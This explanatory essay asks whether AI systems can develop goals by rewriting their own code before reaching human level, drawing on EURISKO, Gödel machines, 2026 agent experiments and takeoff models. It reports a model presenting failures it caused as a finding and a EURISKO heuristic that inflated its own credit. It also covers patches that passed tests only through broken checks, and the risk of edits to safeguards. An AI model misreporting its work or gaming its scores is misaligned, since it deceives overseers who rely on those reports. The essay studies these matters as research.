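# Can AI systems develop goals by rewriting their own code before they reach human-level intelligence?

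## What exactly is in dispute?

AI systems are software, and software can rewrite software, including its own code. Writers on AI have speculated since the middle of the twentieth century that machines might improve themselves this way. They disagree about a more specific forecast, that AI systems will substantially change their own code while they are still less capable than people overall, and will acquire goals in the process. Some critics think that purposeful changes to a complex program are too hard for a system below human level. Others can imagine the rewriting but expect any goals to come from somewhere else, most likely from training.

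In *SelfSearch*, a recent example of such rewriting, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) gave a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands) a copy of its own program and asked it to produce a better version. Each new version did the next round of editing, for ten rounds, in two parallel lineages that could read each other's records. In the run that used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agents wrote themselves a text-search tool in the first round. In round five, one lineage shortened the tool's output by cutting the middle out of long lines of text, which could hide the words the agent had searched for. In round six, an agent in the other lineage worked from the record of that edit and rewrote the tool to centre each excerpt on the match. In round seven, the first lineage reproduced the fault, adopted the repair and checked that the match stayed visible.

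The instructions called for a better agent without mentioning search. The agents chose the search tool themselves after reading records of earlier editing sessions.

### Scaffold, training code and weights

The agents in that experiment could change only part of their own makeup. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the weights, the learned numbers inside the neural network, and Σ is the scaffold, the ordinary program around the network, consisting of its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The search tool is part of the scaffold. Yang and colleagues kept the weights fixed throughout, along with an outer program that ran the agents and limited how long they could work.

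The scaffold is much easier to change deliberately than the weights. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same notation and stores the scaffold as a source-code repository, so a reader can inspect each change before testing the new agent. The weights, however, are a long list of numbers, and neither people nor current models can generally tell from reading them which ones to change to make the system better at, say, searching text.

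Training code, meaning the programs and data pipelines that produce a model's weights, lies between the two. When an AI system edits training code, the change takes effect only once someone runs the training and produces a new model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is an early example. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that AlphaEvolve's work on computing infrastructure may speed up the training of the language model it runs on. Training code matters more as AI laboratories hand over more of their programming to their own models.

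Weights do change during training, usually through gradient descent, which runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from what the designers asked for, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Many writers do not count this as self-modification, because the network does not choose the change. An algorithm written by researchers determines it, using a measure of error that researchers chose. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between two modes of self-improvement. In one, an agent only generates experience, which an outside procedure then uses to update the weights. In the other, the agent edits its own components directly. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an experiment with agents that rewrite their own code, also defines self-improvement narrowly, as a coding task in which an agent modifies its own design, and it leaves the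 underlying models frozen.

One practical reason to side with them is that if gradient descent counted, nearly every neural network ever trained would be a self-modifying system, and the forecast would be trivially true. Code self-modification here therefore means that a system changes the program that makes it work and chooses the change itself. The boundary is still blurry in places. A system that decided when to train itself and on which data would be choosing its changes, even though gradient descent carried them out. Ren and colleagues also describe research, going back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1993, on networks that learn to alter some of their own weights as they run.

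Which layer changes also matters for oversight. Rules on AI self-improvement often depend only on whether the weights have changed. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that this check is incomplete for coding agents. An agent that keeps revising its work gets diminishing returns if the set of changes it can make stays the same, but new tools and tests in the scaffold might enlarge that set while the weights stay frozen. The frozen model would still eventually limit the agent's improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this hypothesis but has not run it.

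### What counts as a goal

The other half of the forecast depends on what "goal" means. For forecasters' purposes, a goal is an outcome that a system steers towards across varied circumstances. They can test for one by blocking the system's usual route and seeing whether it finds another. A chess program, for example, steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. An old clock makes noise, but noise isn't its goal, because it does nothing to get louder when someone muffles it. Forecasters can use this definition without settling the hard question of whether a machine could want something in the way a person does.

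Designers usually start by setting a score or an instruction, which is the *given objective*. In one version of their instruction, Yang and colleagues asked for an agent "with greater ability to improve agents, including itself". Robeyns and colleagues used a formula. Half of an agent's score came from benchmark results, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed, and an agent that ran out of time on a problem lost half its score for that problem. The score was used only to choose which version of the agent would do the next round of editing and serve as its starting point, not to change the model's weights. A given objective is therefore outside the system, and we have to find out whether the system actually steers towards it.

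An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it serves another goal. Repairing the search tool fits this description, because a working search tool is useful to an agent instructed to build a better agent, and there is no sign that the tool mattered to the agent for any other reason. A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) uses the stock example of a machine that maximises the number of paper clips. Such a machine might break out of its first computer in order to make more paper clips, which is its final goal.

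Finally, a change to a program can have a *side effect*, a result that nothing in the system steers towards. In round five, for example, the edit was meant to shorten the output but also hid search results. Later agents removed the fault when they found it.

A system that has rewritten part of itself may well behave in ways nobody planned, but odd behaviour alone is weak evidence that it has developed a goal. Better evidence would be the system producing the same outcome by different means when circumstances change. The kind of goal also matters. Almost any long task creates instrumental goals, in a person or a program, and these can cause harm of their own. The more striking part of the forecast concerns final goals that no designer set.

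### Where the idea came from

The classic argument comes from a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

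The argument needs no premise about the machine's goals. It also starts well above human level, so it does not directly support a forecast about systems below that level. Other pioneers set a lower threshold. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Minsky's sentence does not require the programs to outdo people first. Alan Turing had proposed a gentler approach in 1950, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

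The seed AI, an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the early 2000s, combines these ideas. It is a hypothetical early system that its designers make modest but good at improving itself, so that it can do most of the remaining work of reaching high intelligence. According to Turchin, to start, it would need a model of itself and the ability to access, understand and rewrite its own source code. It would also have to conclude that its final goal requires self-improvement.

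Under the last condition, a system already has a goal before it first rewrites its code, and it modifies itself because doing so would serve that goal. The disputed forecast is that goals develop during the rewriting. People who discuss self-improving AI sometimes conflate these two claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### "Before human level" in late 2026

A human-level system is usually understood as one that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, as well as competent people do it. This definition worked well enough while AI systems trailed people almost everywhere, but it is much harder to apply now. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic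 has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

Some people have concluded that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for AI of about human level) had arrived. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, was more reserved about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

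Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Human graders scored the output against a list of requirements, where full marks would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the important findings.

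In an earlier round of the same project, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

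The Epoch result needs some care because it comes from one small organisation, and Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that an earlier Fable model could usually do in one try. Dropping tasks once models master them tends to leave a test made up of tasks they fail. But other evidence points the same way. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had matched or beaten paid professionals on 15.8% of a varied set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system at the benchmark's release had managed 2.5%, so the figure is rising fast, and December's models are newer than those tested. Even so, Claude Fable 5 fell short of the professionals on most of the projects.

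A reasonable convention is to treat a system as below human level while it falls short on a substantial part of the range of human abilities. "Substantial" is vague, but by any ordinary reading the best models of late 2026 are still below human level, whatever they have done in mathematics. People can therefore check the forecast against existing software. Those who agree with Brockman would object that the period the forecast describes is already over.

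Turchin argued in 2018 that dangerous self-improvement could start before human level, in a system that was much better at writing code than at other tasks. Current models are uneven in roughly this way. Hong and colleagues found them better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Rewriting one's own program involves both kinds of task, since someone or something has to decide which change is worth making and whether it worked.

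### Two separate questions

The forecast joins two claims, and a person can accept one without the other.

*Can a system below human level usefully rewrite itself?* The answer depends largely on "usefully", which here means that the rewrite makes the system better at its work. Yampolskiy notes that some computer viruses alter their own code to escape detection, and they get no better at anything by doing so. Recursive self-improvement also requires each improvement to make the system better at finding the next one. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this.

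*Would rewriting its code give a system goals that it was not given?* The agents that repaired their search tool do not settle this, because they found and fixed the fault while following an instruction that Yang and colleagues had written. A convincing case would have to show that a system pursued a goal other than the one it was given after changing its code. It would also have to show that the change produced that goal, since the training that produced the weights might have done so before the first edit.

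## Why is it hard for a program to improve its own code?

A program that tries to improve itself has to find a worthwhile change among an enormous number of possible ones. Most are useless or harmful, and testing each candidate takes time. Human programmers have these problems too, but a bad edit doesn't impair their ability to program. A self-improving program runs on the code it is editing, so a bad edit can leave it unable to make any more.

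### Possible edits and useful ones

Suppose that a program rewrites ten symbols of its code, and that each symbol can be any of 100 characters. The edit then has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible versions. A computer testing a billion versions per second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. Many single lines of code are longer than ten symbols, and an edit of forty symbols has 10⁸⁰ possible versions. The program also has to choose where to put the edit.

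A computer can't run most strings of symbols, so in practice, search programs stick to edits that obey the grammar of the programming language, or move whole statements around. This leaves far fewer edits to try, but the number of possibilities still multiplies with each further change. In a program of 10,000 statements, there are about 10⁸ ways to copy one statement to another position, and about 10¹⁶ ways to do this twice. Many improvements need several changes together. For example, a new function does nothing until another line calls it, and a line that calls a missing function crashes the program.

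In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) described similar growth in programs that invent new concepts by combining old ones. With 100 starting concepts, for example, the first round has a manageable 10,000 ordered pairs. But a program that builds on its own results might then have 10,000 concepts to combine, which make 100 million pairs. Such programs therefore need *heuristics*, rules of thumb that pick out a small part of the space to search.

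The size of the space would matter less if useful edits were common, because a program could then find them almost by guessing. In circuit design, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. He thought the task would have been beyond the machines of the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion, and that nobody would have needed AI if it had been one in five. The candidates he counted were already plausible, so the share among all possible circuits must have been far lower.

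Useful edits also tend to become rarer as a program improves, because the easy ones are made first. Yampolskiy illustrates this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The compiler ends up faster, but it has no new methods for optimising code.

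### Testing, and surviving the edits

A program that searches for improvements to its own code has to test each candidate, so slow tests make the whole search slow. If one test takes ten minutes, 500 candidates take more than 80 hours. Some tests are quick, such as checking whether the program still starts. Testing whether a new version is better at improving programs takes much longer, because the new version has to improve some programs, which then have to be tested themselves. Lenat found that testing a new rule in his own system took about ten times as much effort as testing a new concept, because a rule might have to produce a dozen concepts, each with its own test, before its value became clear.

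A program that edits its own code without testing each change is likely to break itself. Suppose each edit has a one-half chance of leaving the program working. The chance that it survives ten untested edits in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the program instead tests itself after every edit and restores the previous version whenever the test fails, each successful edit takes two tries on average, so ten successes take about twenty tries.

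This calculation assumes that the edits are independent, so the chance of success stays at one half whatever happened before. Real edits interact, and a careless change to a function the whole program uses can make every later edit riskier, while ten edits to a feature nobody uses may all be safe.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test misses one broken edit in ten, the system will keep about 50 good edits and 5 broken ones out of 100 tries. One in eleven of the kept edits is broken. The chance that ten kept edits are all good is therefore (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%.

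Finally, the code that runs the tests and restores old versions must keep working. A program that can edit this code might break it, and every later edit would then be effectively unchecked. The *SelfSearch* experiment dealt with this by running its agents under an outer program that stayed fixed.

### EURISKO

Lenat's work is the best-known early attempt to build a program that improves its own methods. His first discovery program, AM, looked for interesting mathematical concepts, starting from elementary set theory. AM stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of it. The code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" and get a working definition of a list of lists. By making such changes, and following heuristics about which results deserved more attention,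 AM reached the concept of prime numbers. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved statement about sums of primes.

AM could not change its heuristics, and after a while it stopped finding much. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same format as concepts, so that heuristics could rewrite other heuristics.

In one case, EURISKO used a rule for generalising anything that had often been successful on a heuristic called H12, changing the "and" between its conditions to "or". The new version passed its first relevance check much more often, but was never useful in any more situations than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One that it kept was against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This was a small case of recursive self-improvement, because the system had learned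 something about how to edit itself.

EURISKO's most famous success was in *Traveller*, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, worked out why the winning fleet had won, and turned the reasons into new design rules. Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour.

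After about every 12 hours of running time, Lenat went through EURISKO's results, deleted the rules he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes in the rules of the game, which would be of little use to a real navy.

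EURISKO did much worse when it edited its own code than when it designed fleets of imaginary spaceships, which were not part of the program. It had editable descriptions of about half of its functions, and it discovered that a fast LISP test for equality, EQ, could sometimes replace a slower one, EQUAL. Making this substitution in its own code occasionally improved it but usually introduced bugs. Lenat had also put the control code, which decided what to work on next, in a form that EURISKO could edit, so that the program could improve it. These edits "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat blamed partly on the program's poor grasp of programming.

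EURISKO gave each heuristic a score for its past usefulness, and one new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have edited any ordinary safeguard too, so Lenat put a small layer of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. EURISKO also adopted a rule for deleting every heuristic that a machine had written. That rule was itself machine-written, and by luck EURISKO deleted it early on.

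### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat's first explanation was that simple mathematical concepts have short definitions in LISP, because the language has deep roots in mathematics, and that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful concept. Useful edits were therefore common in the space that AM searched. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its success rate fell.

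Heuristics had no such connection with LISP. EURISKO at first stored each heuristic as two blocks of code, one for when to use it and one for what to do, and some blocks were over a page long. Small changes to this code almost always gave useless rules or worse. Over several years Lenat broke up the blocks into dozens of labelled slots, each with a narrow purpose, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same editing operations then began to produce good heuristics. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the choice of representation is crucial to programs of this kind.

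EURISKO's editing worked only in a notation that suited it, and a person had done much of the work of designing that notation. This is a serious limitation for a program that is supposed to improve itself. EURISKO did learn to add its own slots, about one for every seven new heuristics. But in 500 hours of running on elementary mathematics, it found only 11 valuable heuristics, and none of them was both powerful and specific to the subject.

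Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, also pointed out that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its own results as raw material. AM's most impressive step, from collections of objects to numbers, came from a rule that it used only once. The rule could recognise a few simple patterns in lists, but the numbers it produced had no such structure. AM could explore numbers with its other rules, but it could not repeat the step that had led to them.

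Lenat later put more weight on his programs' lack of knowledge. He and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that AM and EURISKO probably had enough methods but started with too little knowledge, and that a system with little knowledge will also learn slowly. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Lenat started a project called CYC to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he wrote that CYC had about half a million entries and that he expected it to start learning mostly on its own around the end of 1994, but it did not.

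These explanations are compatible, but they all come from hindsight about a few programs. Lenat called his own reasoning circular because he used his criteria for a suitable subject to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from.

### Random edits: genetic programming and automatic repair

Other researchers relied less on hand-made heuristics and more on selection. *Genetic programming* starts with a population of programs, scores each one on a task, discards the worst, and makes new ones by randomly changing and recombining the rest. Its advantage is that nobody needs to understand why a change works. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, found that genetic programming still reached the same limit as AM and EURISKO, because the search becomes unmanageable as programs get more complex.

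GenProg, a bug-repair system, applied the idea to real software. It started with a buggy program, at least one test the program failed, and others it passed. It then deleted statements or copied in others from elsewhere in the program, and searched for a version that passed all the tests. Reusing existing statements made the search much smaller. In 2012, Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs, for about $8 each.

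Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined these repairs in 2015, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that most of the repaired programs did not pass all the tests, which errors in the scripts that checked the results had hidden. They judged that GenProg had correctly fixed only 2 of the 105 bugs. Many of the other repairs simply removed the failing part of the program, and some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a system that could only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed at least as many bugs as GenProg.

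GenProg's main difficulty was therefore telling good edits from bad ones. Tests cover only some of what a program should do, so a search that tries thousands of edits will often find one that passes the tests but is still wrong. A self-editing program that relied on similar tests would carry such mistakes into its next version.

There is also evidence that software is less fragile than this history suggests. Lenat described large programs as being in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", in which almost any random change causes an error. But when Eric Schulte and colleagues tested random changes to 22 programs in *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), more than 30% of the changes made no difference to the test results. Some changes affected code that rarely runs, for instance, and others swapped steps that work equally well in either order. Incomplete tests account for part of the figure, but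 Schulte and colleagues concluded that many of the altered programs still worked.

If 30% of edits survive instead of half, a system that tests every edit still needs only about 33 tries for ten successes. Without testing, its chance of surviving ten edits drops to about six in a million. This robustness makes exploration easier, because a program can accumulate harmless changes without breaking. Occasionally one of them repairs a bug that nobody noticed. But a harmless change usually does nothing useful, so we can't infer much from a high survival rate about how common improvements are.

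### The Gödel machine

If tests can mislead, a program could instead be designed to change its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first concept of a problem solver that can rewrite all of its own code.

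The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and its *utility*, the score that it is supposed to maximise. One part of the program does the ordinary work. Another part goes through possible proofs, looking for a theorem of the form

EU(switch to the new program now) > EU(keep the current program and go on searching).

Here EU is expected utility, the average score over all outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the change. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine will not accept a small improvement if it can prove that waiting is better. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

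In theory this solves the survival problem. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement in expectation, and the machine can make thousands in a row without testing any of them. But the proofs are hard to find. A proof is also a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, just as the number of edits does. Yampolskiy discusses Gödel machines as a variant of a brute-force method that considers every possible program up to some length and picks one that is provably better. The method is certain to find an improvement if there is one, but no real computer could run it.

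AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, but this helps with only part of the problem, because they can only prove statements that have a precise meaning. Mathematicians can prove that a program sorts a list correctly because "sorted" has an exact definition. A coding agent's usefulness depends on what people will ask it to do next month and on how a neural network with billions of weights will react to a new prompt. Nobody knows how to write axioms that describe these things accurately enough to prove that a new prompt is better than the old one. Even with accurate axioms, some real improvements might be impossible to prove, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine would never make those improvements.

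Later researchers kept the self-rewriting but dropped the requirement for proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, accepts changes based on test results, so errors that the tests miss can remain in its code.

### Is there a ceiling on self-improvement?

By the time Hall wrote, AI researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for about fifty years. Self-improvement was one of the topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Hall found that the attempts fell into two groups. Some programs learned from experience, but only within a narrow area their designers had chosen. Others were general, but "learned" only when someone programmed them. Many researchers concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the *bootstrap fallacy*.

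There is also a theoretical argument that any learning system fast enough to be useful must have limits. Every learning system needs some built-in bias, a tendency to try certain explanations before others, because there are too many possibilities to try them all. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, and makes the system more likely to get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

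Hall thought the failures showed only that particular programs had a ceiling, not that all possible programs do. Evolution also works by searching, and by the same logic it should have stopped at single-celled life. Hall's favourite counterexample was science. Individual scientists get stuck in their biases, but a community of them can try many biases and keep the ones that work, with no obvious limit to what it can learn.

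He concluded that open-ended self-improvement is possible but would take a community of AI systems, each at the level of a research scientist, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined. This is a reasonable inference from the example of science, but science shows only that such a community is enough, and something simpler might be enough too.

Another of Hall's reasons for expecting slow progress no longer holds. Automatic programming was one of the weakest areas of AI in 2007, and he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Hall reported one explanation from the computer scientist Lou Steinberg. A description of what a program should do can be much shorter than the program only if the reader can fill in the gaps, which can take any amount of knowledge about the world. Coding is now one of the things AI systems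 do best, because language models supplied much of this knowledge.

### What language models changed

A language model trained on a large amount of human code has learned a great deal about which changes make sense. It can read a function, guess its purpose and propose an edit that fits. The number of possible edits is still astronomical, but most of the model's proposals come from a tiny subset in which useful edits are much more common. Lenat had tried to get a similar effect by redesigning the notation and then by entering knowledge by hand.

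Joel Lehman and colleagues tested this idea in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They replaced the random edits in genetic programming with edits from a language model trained on records of changes to real software. In one experiment, they put bugs into a short program and counted how often a single edit fixed all of them. With random edits, the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, reaching zero at five bugs. The language model's success rate held up until the fifth bug because it could make several related changes at once, which is what random edits are worst at.

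Lehman and colleagues then used the method to evolve programs that design simple walking robots in a simulator. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the model's original training did not include this task. However, Yu and colleagues point out that the system could not rewrite the parts of itself that produced the improvements.

In Yu and colleagues' system, one coding agent edits a program that trains a neural network to steer an optimisation algorithm, and a second agent edits both agents' instructions. Starting from a deliberately naive program, the agents produced versions within 100 rounds of editing that beat the best human designs on three kinds of optimisation problem. A version that crashes gets no score, and the system never builds on it, so a failed edit wastes only one round and does no lasting damage.

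Testing is still a large part of the work. Each round includes training a network and testing it five times on a set of problems. To save computing power, Yu and colleagues trained the candidates for only a quarter as long as the final version, so the agents had to choose which versions to build on using rough estimates of how good each one was.

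## Does useful self-modification start at a threshold, and does it come before human level?

Now that language models can propose sensible edits, a system well below human level can improve parts of its own code. Forecasters disagree about what happens as such systems get better. Some expect the gains to stay small until a system crosses a threshold, after which each improvement leads to more. Others expect a gradual rise without a threshold. Still others think self-modification won't matter until other methods have produced human-level AI.

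### Von Neumann and Minsky

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first computers, described such a threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He was puzzled that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over millions of years their descendants have become more complicated. Yet one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need both a full description of it and instructions for assembling it.

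Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, a process he thought could become "explosive". He used "complexity" to mean how much a machine can do, which he admitted he couldn't measure. He guessed that the minimum would be millions of simple parts.

He also worked out how a machine could get past this minimum. It carries a tape that describes the whole machine apart from the tape. One component reads the tape and builds a new machine from it, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and a third runs these steps in order and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine both follows the tape and copies it, the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Offspring inherit random changes to the tape, some of which will be useful. According to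 *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he thought self-copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires. His threshold therefore applies to blind changes over many generations, and a program that chooses its own edits might face a different one.

Marvin Minsky applied the idea to programs that improve themselves on purpose. In a 1966 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that such a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He thought the programs of his day fell just short because they could "only deal with the improvement of programs much simpler than themselves". He expected rapid progress once programs met these requirements.

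Minsky did not say how much understanding is enough. EURISKO had descriptions of about half of its own functions and could sometimes recognise a good new rule. It arguably met both requirements to a small degree, but rapid self-improvement did not follow.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to make the first requirement precise in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They propose that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it is capable of *introspection*, by which they mean a program's ability to simulate its own code and use the results to decide what to change. This ability need not involve consciousness.

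A program might seem unable to contain its own full description, because the description would have to contain another description, and so on. Programmers get around this with a *quine*, a program that prints its own source code. It stores a template as data and uses the template twice, much as von Neumann's machine uses its tape. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene generalises the trick. For any computable operation on source code, there is a program that behaves as if someone had applied the operation to that program's own code. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a program with source code e that produces a successor

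e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).

Here f_T simulates the program for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M edits the code in response. Without the limit T, some simulations would never finish.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this type can reach any source code through a finite series of self-edits, and that no part of it is immune to change. Conversely, a finite program that can make any edit it chooses must contain a description of itself and machinery for reading it, assuming that it works out every edit itself and nobody supplies it with its own code from outside. They also prove that no general procedure can tell, for every possible new version, whether it is an improvement, and that the design is equivalent to a Gödel machine if V accepts only changes that come with a proof of their value.

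Zhang and colleagues conjecture that below some level of self-knowledge, errors accumulate and progress stalls, while above it each round of self-modification brings real gains. Their theorems do not show this. The proof that self-edits can reach any source code uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it covers paths to bad programs as well as good ones. Their claim that today's language models fall short is a judgement based on a review of experiments. For example, models can only partly predict their own behaviour, and they often fail to correct their own mistakes. Models also can't read their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can take in at once.

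The most important assumption for forecasting is that nobody supplies the code. A coding agent usually gets its source code by opening a file, so the theorem does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues would say that such an agent depends on outside help and is not fully autonomous. This is fair, but the agent can still make useful edits.

The formal condition also has little to do with intelligence. A short program can meet it even if its evaluator is poor. People do not meet it, because nobody can read out or simulate their own brain, yet they improve AI systems every year. The conjecture may be right about what complete independence requires, but it does not establish whether useful self-modification comes before or after human-level intelligence.

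### The return factor

Another way to define a threshold is by how much each improvement helps with the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to by splitting atoms in a pile of uranium. For self-improvement, k is the *return factor*, the average number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible.

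Suppose that all improvements are the same size, and count the first as 1. It leads to k more improvements, which lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

With k = 0.5, the total is twice the first gain, and with k = 0.9 it is ten times the first gain. In both cases progress levels off. With k = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. With k = 1.1, the total after 50 further rounds is about 1,280 times the first gain.

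This model has a threshold at k = 1. Raising k from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the total only from about 1.7 to 2, while an equal step from 0.9 to 1 turns a tenfold gain into an unlimited one. People who saw only the effect of the first step would have little reason to expect the effect of the second.

The first nuclear reactor behaved in this way. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the pile a little at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose, then levelled off. After the last pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. By then k was 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay, and without them the reaction would have been below the threshold. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a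 second.

The time each round takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the *generation time*, therefore matters as much as the return factor k. A change to an agent's scaffold can take effect within minutes, while training a new model can take months. If k = 1.1 and each round takes six months, the gain per round doubles in just over three and a half years. If each round takes ten minutes, it doubles in about 73 minutes. People could therefore have years to react to one system and almost no time to react to another with the same k.

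The formula 1/(1 − k) assumes that k stays the same, which is unlikely. Programmers and programs both tend to find the easy improvements first, which lowers k. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case, the "intelligence fizzle", in which the return on work grows only with its logarithm. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gets back log(1,000), or about 6.908 units. Reinvesting these raises the total return only to log(1,006.908), or about 6.915. Another round adds less than 0.00001. But k could also rise, because a more capable system might find improvements that it couldn't find before.

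Treating all improvements as the same size is also questionable, because intelligence has no agreed scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess programs as an example. Their progress looks linear on the usual rating scale, which is logarithmic, but exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether gains are shrinking or growing can therefore depend on which scale a forecaster uses.

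Economic models contain a similar threshold. One of them, by Davidson and colleagues, tracks A, the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power into research. If the amount of computing power is fixed, the rate of growth of A is proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β).

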